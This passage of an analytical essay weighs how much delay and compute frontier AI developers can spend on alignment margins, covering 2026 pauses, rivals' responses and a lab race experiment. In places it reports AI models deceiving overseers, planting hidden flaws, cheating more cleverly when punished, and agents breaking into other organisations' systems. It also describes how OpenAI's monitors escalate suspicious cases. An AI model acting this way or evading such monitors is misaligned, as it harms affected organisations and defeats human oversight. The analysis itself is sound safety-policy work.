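| 50% | 5 years |
| 70% | 3 years |
| 90% | 13 months |
| 99% | 2.4 months |

To fit the ten-year job into a three-month lead, AI would have to do about 98.5% of it 100 times as fast. The time spent on training runs and on people checking results would have to shrink to almost nothing. The ten years and the factor of 100 are only examples, but Kokotajlo uses similar figures. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could solve the problem in a few years.

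His condition is that the AIs are already aligned and are not deceiving anyone. Sceptics object most strongly to this condition, because a developer that could be sure of it would already have solved much of the problem. Misaligned AI researchers could produce work that looked sound but left a flaw in their successors, and the faster they worked, the less of it people could check. Leike would begin with a system whose work people can still check, which makes the start of the process safer. This helps less later, when each generation of AIs has to check a more capable one.

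Rivals would have the same kind of labour. If they used it for capability research, a three-month lead might shrink while the careful developer was spending it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz describes a proposal by the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak to keep people in charge by using aligned AIs to monitor and contain misaligned ones. Mowshowitz thinks that even this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. He calls the companies' approach "The Plan is No Plan", meaning that they gradually improve their present methods and hope for the best.

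### How large the margin has to be

The argument's conclusions depend on how large the required margin is. A single company cannot keep a large enough margin if the time required is longer than its lead, which may be a few months. The United States cannot do so if the time required is longer than the American lead over China. The case for a ten-year delay has to be stronger still. The doubts about hidden faults and human checking make the claim about companies quite plausible for anyone who wants very small risk, but they do much less to show that the required margin is ten years rather than two.

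Alignment work that takes years also does not always delay a developer by years. During 2025, Anthropic's models became better behaved and more capable at the same time. The work uses up a lead only if the developer has to stop increasing capability while doing it. The AI Futures Project expects much of the work near superintelligence to be of this kind, because some faults will not exist until the systems are that capable.

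Developers could collect evidence on this before then by recording how long each serious fault takes to find and fix, and whether the fix still works in the next, more capable model. If repairs become quicker and last longer, the case for a margin of years weakens. Christiano's observation that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly supports that case. Developers could also measure *f* directly by timing alignment projects with and without AI help and recording how much of the remaining time goes to human checking.

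Passing alignment tests would be weak evidence if the tests could not catch a system that was hiding its aims. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its system is aligned, and an aligned system always passes. If a misaligned system would also pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the developer's confidence only to about 53%. If it would pass just 10% of the time, confidence rises to about 91%. To learn how often its tests miss problems, a developer can deliberately train hidden faults into models and see how many a separate team finds. If the team missed most of them, a few more months of the same tests would help little.

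## How much time and capability a larger margin costs

The margin a developer can keep depends on how much of its lead each precaution uses up, and estimates for a single precaution can differ widely. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the same postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and two or three days is about 3%.

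### Why six weeks may cost only days

The six weeks are the calendar delay, and the two to three days are the effective delay, or how much later a given capability arrives. The effective delay is shorter because researchers can keep improving their methods, preparing better data and training existing models further while the run is delayed. For the effective delay to be 2.5 days, this work has to make up for about 94% of the six weeks.

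According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that Anthropic's smaller-scale research is continuing and will offset some of the delay, but by no means all of it. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore about how much of the lost time other research can recover.

They are also measuring different things. Amodei compares Anthropic with its competitors over the next few months. If a model due in March comes out in mid-April, customers spend six weeks comparing Anthropic's older model with whatever its rivals have released, and the company may never recover the lost sales. Lifland asks when AI will become dangerous. That may be several models away, which leaves time for continuing research to make up most of the delay. The delay could therefore be expensive for Anthropic but give the world's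 alignment researchers only two or three extra days before dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic's own alignment team would get the full six weeks, but only to prepare this one run.

Even the figure of two to three days could be too high. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on their later training anyway. If so, part of the gap was in the normal cycle and added no delay. But some problems show up only in a full-sized run, so postponing the run also postpones finding and fixing them.

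### Waiting before a new model joins the research

Lifland expects Anthropic's 14-day waiting period to have a larger effect than the six-week postponement if the company keeps to the waiting period throughout takeoff, when AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up. He gives estimates for two milestones. The earlier one is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best people at AI research and so automates it fully. The later one is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate nearly all white-collar work. The table also shows his estimates for the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

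| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to the Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to the Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

A short calculation helps explain these figures. Suppose a new model lets a company do research *k* times as fast as the old one. If the company waits *w* days before using the new model, it does work that would have taken only *w*/*k* days with it, so it loses *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days. With a 14-day wait, the loss is about 1.3 days if the new model speeds up research by 10%, and 7 days if it doubles the speed. The company would lose two weeks over about eleven models of the first kind or two of the second.

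The loss per model cannot exceed the waiting period, however good the model is. But the loss gets closer to that limit as AI does more of the research and each new model makes a bigger difference. Developers may also finish models more often. Both effects fit the table, where the delay roughly doubles between the two milestones.

Lifland's estimates for the longer wait are medians of wide distributions, and he calls them highly uncertain. He also assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, assumptions he considers generous. Anthropic's own rule is narrower. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, it covers models that advance the frontier, and the company decides which research counts as capability work. If the rule doesn't cover small upgrades, researchers can get much of a new model's benefit through a series of them without waiting.

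### Moving compute from capability to safety

A developer can also increase its margin by shifting compute from capabilities to safety. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it paused some frontier training and moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Gan's model of takeoff can be used to estimate how much time such a shift adds. In the model, a developer normally puts 50% of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety research, and gets through takeoff in 18 months. Calculating the length of takeoff for any other research share takes four steps.

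1. The speed of progress depends on how capable the current models are, since they help with research, and on how much compute the research uses. Compute has diminishing returns, so four times as much of it only doubles the speed.
2. The developer's total compute doubles every six months. At a constant research share, the speed that compute makes possible therefore doubles every twelve.
3. Reaching the end of takeoff takes a fixed total of research, whatever the share. With a share of *x* percent, the amount completed by month *T* is proportional to √*x* × (2^(*T*/12) − 1).
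4. Setting this equal to what the original developer completes in 18 months gives 2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

For a share of 40%, √(50/40) is about 1.118 and the last bracket is about 1.828, so the right-hand side is about 3.044. Takeoff then lasts 12 × log₂(3.044), or about 19.3 months.

The next table adds how much safety learning the developer would gain if all the compute taken from capability went to safety. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute.

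| Capability research | Safety research | Length of takeoff | Delay | Extra safety knowledge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 18 months | none | – |
| 45% | 10% | 18.6 months | 18 days | 25% |
| 40% | 15% | 19.3 months | 39 days | 46% |
| 25% | 30% | 22.1 months | 4.1 months | 112% |

On these assumptions, shifting the first five points of compute is well worth the delay. It adds less than three weeks over a year and a half, and in Gan's model the extra knowledge lowers the danger of having the final system in use by about a third. A ten-point shift roughly halves that danger and adds five and a half weeks of effective delay. That is close to the calendar length of Anthropic's postponement, and about fifteen times the effective delay the AI Futures Project thinks that postponement causes.

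If a developer halved its research share of compute, an 18-month takeoff would lengthen by only about four months. Because of diminishing returns, the developer would still work at about 71% of its former speed, which alone would stretch takeoff to about 25.5 months. But its compute keeps growing, so a slower developer does its later work with more chips, which reduces the total to 22.1 months. The result does not depend heavily on diminishing returns. If research speed were proportional to compute, and takeoff still lasted 18 months at a 50% share, a cut to 40% would stretch it to 19.7 months instead of 19.3.

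Larger safety commitments need not eliminate a developer's lead either. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In the example above, giving safety a third of the compute for both kinds of research would leave about 37% for capability, and takeoff would last 19.8 months. A developer with a three-month lead could absorb the 1.8-month delay once, but it would use up more than half of that lead.

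Growing compute also shortens the delay caused by a complete halt to capability research. By Gan's equations, a six-week halt at the start of takeoff would postpone the end of takeoff by only about 15 days. The same halt would postpone it by 25 days if it came after nine months, and by the full six weeks if it came just before the end. A developer that wants to pause with the least delay should therefore do so early. But Gan places three-quarters of the danger of a full-speed takeoff in its last three months, when a pause causes the most delay and researchers would have the most relevant systems to study.

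These estimates all assume that a developer's compute grows at the same rate whatever it does. If investors responded to a pause by funding fewer chips, the slower developer would not have more compute later, and its delay would be longer. The formula also counts only chips as an input to research. Anthropic has moved people as well, and a developer can't divide a small group of unusually good researchers as finely as its chips.

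### Making customers pay instead

In Gan's paper on allocation, a developer can take compute for safety from serving customers rather than from capability research, so every capability still arrives on its original date. Gan supposes that customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff. If the developer spends the freed compute mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts lower. Letting the developer cut capability research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

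Early spending on safety works better because the knowledge gained reduces the danger in every later month. Customers also lose less early on, because the models they give up are weaker.

Taking safety compute from capability research sometimes does less harm than taking it from customers. Slower research still hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute they will get after takeoff. If they would then receive more than 63.5% of the developer's compute, Gan finds it better to take safety compute from them now and finish on time. Below that share, capability research should contribute too. Gan notes that at least 73% of one frontier company's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. When research gets that much compute, a cut to it causes less delay and does less harm than a cut to customers' compute.

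For a company in a race, though, Gan's calculation leaves out the effect of lost revenue. Gan studies one developer under a regulator and counts the services that customers lose, with the growth of compute fixed in advance. A real developer that served its customers less well would lose some of them to rivals, and would then have less revenue to buy next year's chips. Its margin would not delay it at first but might delay it considerably later. Withholding a finished model from sale has the same effect. The company's researchers can still use the model, so the company keeps its technical position while its income falls.

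### The measured cost of monitoring

Gan's figures come from a model with assumed inputs. OpenAI has published an estimate from its own operations that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% in compute, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this is extra compute on top of the inference being monitored, not the share of OpenAI's compute that goes to safety, and that it varies a great deal with the type of work. Inference means running a model rather than training it, but reinforcement learning also needs a lot of inference because the model has to attempt each task before anyone can reward it.

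The system first runs detectors that use little compute on the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). When they detect something suspicious, they pass the case to specialised AI agents, and more powerful agents take over if necessary. Xataka reports that OpenAI requires this monitoring during reinforcement learning and tool-using tests for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, and whenever anyone runs its more capable model Astra. Most traffic needs only the initial detectors, which presumably helps keep the overhead at 20%.

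In Leike's terms, this is a performance tax of 20%. A company with a fixed number of chips could do about 17% less monitored work. If the tax applied to all of the company's capability research, takeoff would end at about 19 months instead of 18 under Gan's formula. One month is the most this tax could delay the end of takeoff in his example, because it would not apply to pretraining and other unmonitored work.

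A month is little time to give up for a chance to catch a model misbehaving during training, but the 20% covers only compute. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its models must now train without live internet access, pass a safety review before each new stage, and show stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It acknowledges that these requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

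Monitoring also works better when a model states its intentions in its reasoning. In OpenAI's example, a monitor can more easily catch a model that writes that it intends to cheat than one that cheats without mentioning it. A developer might therefore have to give up a training method that makes a model more capable but its reasoning harder to follow. The developer would lose that capability on top of the 20%, and would lose more if the most effective methods also obscured the model's reasoning the most.

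### One-off and recurring costs

A developer whose models each help build the next has to consider whether a precaution will take time once or with every model. Some of Anthropic's recent work seems to need doing only once. UA.News reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is replacing outside software with its own, and later models will benefit from both. But a waiting period or a safety review has to be repeated for each model.

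Recurring handicaps can also compound, as Leike warned, if each model inherits the previous model's handicap and adds its own. The table compares three invented cases in which a generation normally takes twelve weeks. In the first, the developer loses six weeks once. In the second, every generation takes 10% longer than normal. In the third, each generation takes 10% longer than the one before it.

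| Generations completed | Six weeks lost once | 10% longer each time | 10% longer, compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 weeks | 1 week | 1 week |
| 3 | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 6 | 6 weeks | 7 weeks | 30 weeks |

The precaution that seems to set a developer back the most at first sets it back the least after six generations. A developer that compared margins by how much they set back the next model would choose badly, and it would probably not notice until the compounding was well under way.

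If Anthropic repeated the six-week postponement with every model, the number of generations a lead could cover would therefore depend on which estimate of the effective delay is right. At six weeks per model, a three-month lead would cover two generations, and a developer would have to save its margin for the one or two models that worried it most. At 2.5 days per model, the same lead would cover about 36 generations, and a developer could keep its margin permanently.

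Both calculations assume that only precautions change the developer's lead. But a developer that is better at research than its rivals gains ground between precautions. If it gained a week on them with every generation, it could spend a week per generation on its margin indefinitely without reducing its lead. A developer whose rivals were gaining on it would use up its lead sooner than calculated.

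A fixed waiting period takes up a larger share of each model generation as generations get shorter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. If each had triggered a 14-day wait, the company's capability researchers would have spent 42 days, or about a third of those four months, without their newest model. At one model a month, they would spend nearly half their time without it.

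### The price of a week when progress speeds up

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October and concluded, in a report published on 5 November, that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes the main measurement, which is that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

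METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, and attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. METR put that share at around 80%, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff who used the best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, because they put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as the whole company's.

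The doubling deserves some caution. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and AI may have improved more on these than on other tasks. METR also warned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. However, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of the conclusions matched his own, though he found it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

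If the doubling is real, a week of effective delay now means giving up about twice as much capability as before. In six weeks without any progress, Anthropic would forgo gains that once took it about eleven weeks to achieve, or between eight and eighteen weeks across METR's plausible range. The effect on its lead depends on whether its rivals have sped up too. Suppose a leader is ahead by an amount of progress that used to take six months. If everyone now moves twice as fast, a rival can make that progress in three months, so six weeks of effective delay uses up half of the lead instead of a quarter. If only the leader has sped up, its lead should be growing, and it can delay for longer than before and still stay ahead. METR measured only Anthropic, so its report doesn't establish which case describes the industry.

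The finding also helps estimate how much time a developer would lose to a waiting period today. If AI accounts for 80% of a 90% increase in speed, Anthropic is working at 1.9 times its old rate with the extra AI help and would be working at about 1.18 times without it. Researchers who went back to the earlier level of AI help for 14 days would therefore lose about five days of work. A developer's previous model is much better than anything from that earlier period, so a 14-day wait should currently delay work by less than five days per model.

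When the pace of AI research increases, the amount of capability a developer gives up for a margin also depends on whether safety work speeds up. If AI doubled the speed of both capability and alignment research, an alignment job that used to take six weeks would take three, and a rival would make as much progress in those three weeks as it once made in six. The developer would give up no more capability than before. But METR's figure is for well-specified tasks, and much alignment research is hard to specify or check. If alignment research sped up by only 30% while capability research sped up by 90%, the six-week job would take about four and a half weeks, and in that time a rival would make almost nine weeks of progress at the old rate. The developer would then give up nearly 50% more capability for the same margin, even though the job took less time.

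## How much lead there is to spend and how rivals respond to restraint

Any delay in releasing a model shortens its developer's lead, and leads in this industry are already short. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the position of top model changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. A model that would have led for seven weeks leads for only one if its developer releases it six weeks late and the next rival model arrives on time.

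Losing first place is routine, though. The lead has changed seventeen times among a handful of companies, so the same few keep returning to the top. A careful developer can fall behind at times, but it has to stay close enough to retake the lead. How long it can delay depends on how far behind the others are and whether they respond by slowing down, carrying on or speeding up.

### How far apart developers are

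Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are usually a few months apart at most and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six months to a year, according to an Associated Press report carried by the television station WPXI. A December article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have been about seven months behind the American frontier on average. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones by only about four months, according to another Epoch estimate in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The two Epoch figures seem inconsistent because Chinese companies such as Moonshot make some of the strongest open models. However, an average over a long period can be larger than the current gap, and the two comparisons may use different measures.

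Release dates can also misstate a lead. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. Between American companies, release dates could err in either direction, since the closest rival may also be holding back a stronger model. A developer that thinks it is three months ahead might be one month behind, so it can't confidently plan to use up a third of its lead.

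A developer that falls behind does not lose its customers at once. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that leads on benchmarks have a half-life of six to 12 months, while the cost of switching suppliers lasts. Many businesses have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, deeply into how they produce software. But Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that two customers supplied almost a quarter of Anthropic's revenue last year, and that many of its largest customers have no long contracts.

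On the developer platform Vercel, cheaper models gained much of the usage as they caught up, but the leader kept most of the spending, at least over four months. Yeni Şafak reports that open models handled more than half of Vercel's text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, while Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending.

### Followers that learn from the leader

A leader that pauses for a month may lose less than a month of its lead, because followers learn from the companies ahead of them and have less to learn when those companies slow down. A follower can train its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), buy training data and practice environments months later for far less than the leader paid, or copy a method that someone else has already shown to work. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another.

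ChinaTalk, building on work by the American think tank IFP, estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones, instead of six or seven, without the help they get from following them. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP calculates that distillation reduces that lead by about six and a half months, although the evidence for this is scarce.

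An invented example shows how much drafting could matter. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and works at half speed for a year, so it makes as much progress as it used to make in six months. The follower keeps its own effort the same.

| Share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader's | Follower's progress in the year | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months' worth | 1 month |
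| Half | 9 months' worth | 4 months |
| All | 6 months' worth | 7 months |

In the middle case, the leader gives up six months of progress and loses three months of its lead. In practice, the effect would also come late, because the follower could keep learning for a while from models already on the market.

IFP's figures also give a rough estimate of how many months of progress extra compute is worth. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months if all four are worth the same. American developers that gave up a quarter of their compute would then lose about 1.3 months of progress, and those that gave up half would lose about 3.3. They would still be ahead of China in either case. A single American developer that halved its compute would lose the same 3.3 months to its domestic rivals, which is probably its whole lead over them.

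ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. The argument assumes that all the American developers slow down together. It is much less reassuring for one company acting alone, because the rivals that threaten its position have similar amounts of compute and presumably depend less on copying. Each month of delay should therefore shrink its lead over them by almost a month.

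The effect of a delay also depends on what the leader delays. Slowing research makes its best system arrive later, while holding back only releases lets research continue at the same speed and makes followers wait longer for new models to learn from. ChinaTalk gives the example of American developers holding each model for an extra six months when drafting off American models gains China about six months. Chinese developers then lose about six months of new models, so the gap between the best models on sale may hardly change, and the gap between the best models in existence might even widen.

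One developer can't get this benefit by delaying its releases alone, because followers can still learn from its competitors' releases. Delaying a release also does little to reduce the main danger an alignment margin is meant to guard against, because the company can still use the model internally to help build its successor. So a release delay, which preserves a lead better than other kinds of delay, adds the least to the margin unless the company also restricts its own use of the model.

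Developers are trying to stop distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for customers who are harvesting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these defences hold, American leads should grow. But followers would then depend less on the leader's progress, so each month of delay in the leader's research would shrink its lead by closer to a full month.

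The defences are weakest in programming, because a model has to send its edits and commands to the customer's computer, where a follower can train on them and check the code by running it. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges in a campaign aimed at software engineering and long tasks. It also reports that Chinese developers are closest to the frontier in coding by AI agents, and that they appear to have copied most from leading models in this area. Most AI research is software work, so a system also needs this skill to help build its successors.

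### How people responded to a rival in a laboratory race

Economists can work out how a rational rival would respond to restraint, but a company's managers may respond differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July, is one of the few studies to observe people making these decisions. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the task, and the main analysis covers 338. Each participant ran an imaginary company racing against one other company.

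In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an unsafe one moved them a step and a half. An unsafe choice also immediately earned 2.4 points if the rival chose safely and 2 if the rival chose unsafely, while a safe choice earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

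A player who won or tied might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk set at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The next table applies these rules to a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses safely.

| Maximum risk | Expected points if never unsafe | If unsafe once | If unsafe every time |
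|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

One unsafe choice is enough to break the tie and win the whole prize, and it carries a risk of at most 10%, so the temptation is almost as strong when the maximum risk is 90% as when it is 60%. That may help explain why *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found no significant difference in how safely players chose under the two maximums, although it had predicted that they would be safer at 90%. A separate test of players' appetite for risk also did not predict how often they chose unsafely.

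When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players copied their rivals. After a rival's unsafe choice, the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round were between 1.8 and 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. In the kind of model the researchers had preregistered, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

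The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just chosen safely, each step a player was behind raised that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and is not significant if the model omits the player's first-round choice. The estimated effect is reversed among players who had just chosen unsafely, with those who were ahead more likely to do so again.

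The rules also gave losing players a reason to be careless that no real company has. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payments for unsafe choices at no risk. A company that falls behind in AI would still suffer from a catastrophe, including one caused by its own system. The players were also strangers in a short game, without a company's staff, customers and regulators, and their risks fell on nobody else.

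The most useful result for a careful developer is that players were more likely to switch to safe development when their rival had just chosen it. This gives some support to the idea that restraint can spread. But after every round, players saw exactly what their rival had done, while frontier companies see each other's product launches and very little of each other's safety work.

### Four delays in 2026

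Developers' conduct also provides some evidence. The table lists four delays in 2026 for which a company gave safety or security as the reason.

| Delay | Length | Main reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held Mythos back from the public | About 4 months, February to June | Unfinished safeguards against use in cyberattacks | Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter |
| OpenAI paused some of its training | 2 weeks for some work, in August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | It began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
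| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite; it had planned an October release | Safety | Anthropic arguably had the best model in late October |
| Anthropic postponed pretraining | At least 6 weeks, November to January | Protection of model weights, and alignment | Too early to say |

Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos is the best example of a developer holding back alone. In October, Amodei answered criticism of Anthropic by listing nine decisions that had cost it money. He said that Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February but gave it only to a few partners, who used it to strengthen their cyber defences, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). The list also included Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026).

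Amodei says Anthropic gave up much of its lead, but the company's revenue kept growing. Yeni Şafak reports quarterly revenue growth of 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Together, these figures imply that revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, even though Mythos was off the market for most of the second quarter. Sales might have grown even faster with Mythos available, but nobody can observe that.

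The slower third quarter is no better a measure of the cost. In June, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Mythos 5 and another new model, Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Mowshowitz blames the weak quarter on other things, including unpopular versions of Claude Opus and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also on thezvi, he accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

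In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. Astra went on sale on 3 September and impressed customers, but it must have done most of its training before the pause, so its success doesn't show whether the pause set OpenAI back. Any setback would show up in later models, where it would be hard to separate from the effects of OpenAI's decision on 28 September to stop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Dagens PS, citing the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*, gives safety as the reason for that decision.

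OpenAI probably lost more by that decision. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and a month later Mowshowitz judged on thezvi that Anthropic had "the clearly best offering", at least until OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models appeared. Google's new model, Argon, was still in its evaluation period, and he doubted it matched Opus 5.5. Moonshot was selling its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price. This is one blogger's ranking, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have changed it.

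Postponing a training run has had no visible effect on Anthropic's products so far. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to the blog Tech Trenches, while the run was on hold. Customers will notice any gap only when the next model would have been ready. The effective delay may also be much shorter than six weeks, as the AI Futures Project's estimate implies.

These cases show that a frontier developer can survive a delay of weeks or a few months. They don't show whether it could keep a margin far above the alignment threshold. The longest delay, four months for Mythos, was meant to protect the public from misuse of the model. It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's current delay is for alignment. When the company first disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, it said the reason was to protect the weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic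 Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Amodei added alignment as a reason in his November essay.

During the later delays, between August and November, the two strongest companies also each held something back, which limited what either could lose to the other. A developer that stopped for six months while its main rival kept going would be in a much worse position than any company was in 2026.

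### Whether restraint brought restraint

Rivals were quicker to match promises than delays. Altman matched Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators and said that safety concerns meant OpenAI would no longer list its shares in 2026. He conceded little by ruling out a 2026 listing, since Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* points out that OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready before the following year. The article calls his remark "doubtless a cheeky dig at his arch-rival".

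Ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 to answer the success of Astra, according to Reuters as cited by Dagens PS. Anthropic saw no contradiction, explaining that it wanted a slowdown for models that could fully automate AI research, not for the ones on sale. That position is coherent and fits the idea of an alignment threshold for systems that build other systems, but it also lets a company ask for future restraint while competing as hard as before.

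OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, and by late October Anthropic had decided to postpone its training run. Anthropic may have been responding to OpenAI, but both companies were also reacting to that summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The order of events is therefore weak evidence of what either would have done if the other had carried on. On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other frontier developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the declaration has no numerical threshold, no timetable and nobody to enforce it.

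In the simple two-team race model, a developer keeps a larger margin when it has a larger lead. Two of Anthropic's decisions fit this. It held Mythos back when it believed it was months ahead, and it announced its training delay when its models were again among the best. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits less well, because Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI or was about to. With so few cases, OpenAI's decision is at most a hint that fear of an incident can outweigh fear of a rival.

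Anthropic seems to care a lot about staying ahead. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", which was among the complaints that led to Amodei's list. A company that believed this without qualification would never take a margin longer than its lead. The summer of 2026 suggests that the belief is too strong, since Anthropic struggled against OpenAI for a quarter, recovered with its next release, and was still able to postpone a training run afterwards.

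### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors "that do not adopt similar constraints", in Yeni Şafak's wording. It also warned that the wider industry may not adopt such measures, which would leave risks that its own precautions could not remove, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Together, these warnings are the company's own version of the case for shared margins. But a company lists every plausible risk in a prospectus to protect itself from lawsuits, so the warnings are better evidence that Anthropic takes the possible slowdown seriously than of how large it would be.

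According to the same document, more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote a draft in which Anthropic calls a continuous and overlapping series of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Customers move to the newest model because it is available, and if it were late, most would presumably keep using the previous one for a few more weeks. A delay would therefore put at risk only the revenue that customers took to a competitor in the meantime, not 80% of sales.

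Anthropic could afford to lose some revenue. At the third-quarter rate, six weeks of revenue is about $7.8 billion, and thezvi reports that the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its share sale raised another $81 billion. Losing all sales for six weeks would have used up about 6% of the June figure. Losses would be harder to afford over several years, because Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers and owes the money whatever its sales, according to Yeni Şafak. If customers left during a long delay, Anthropic would be paying for computers it could not fully use.

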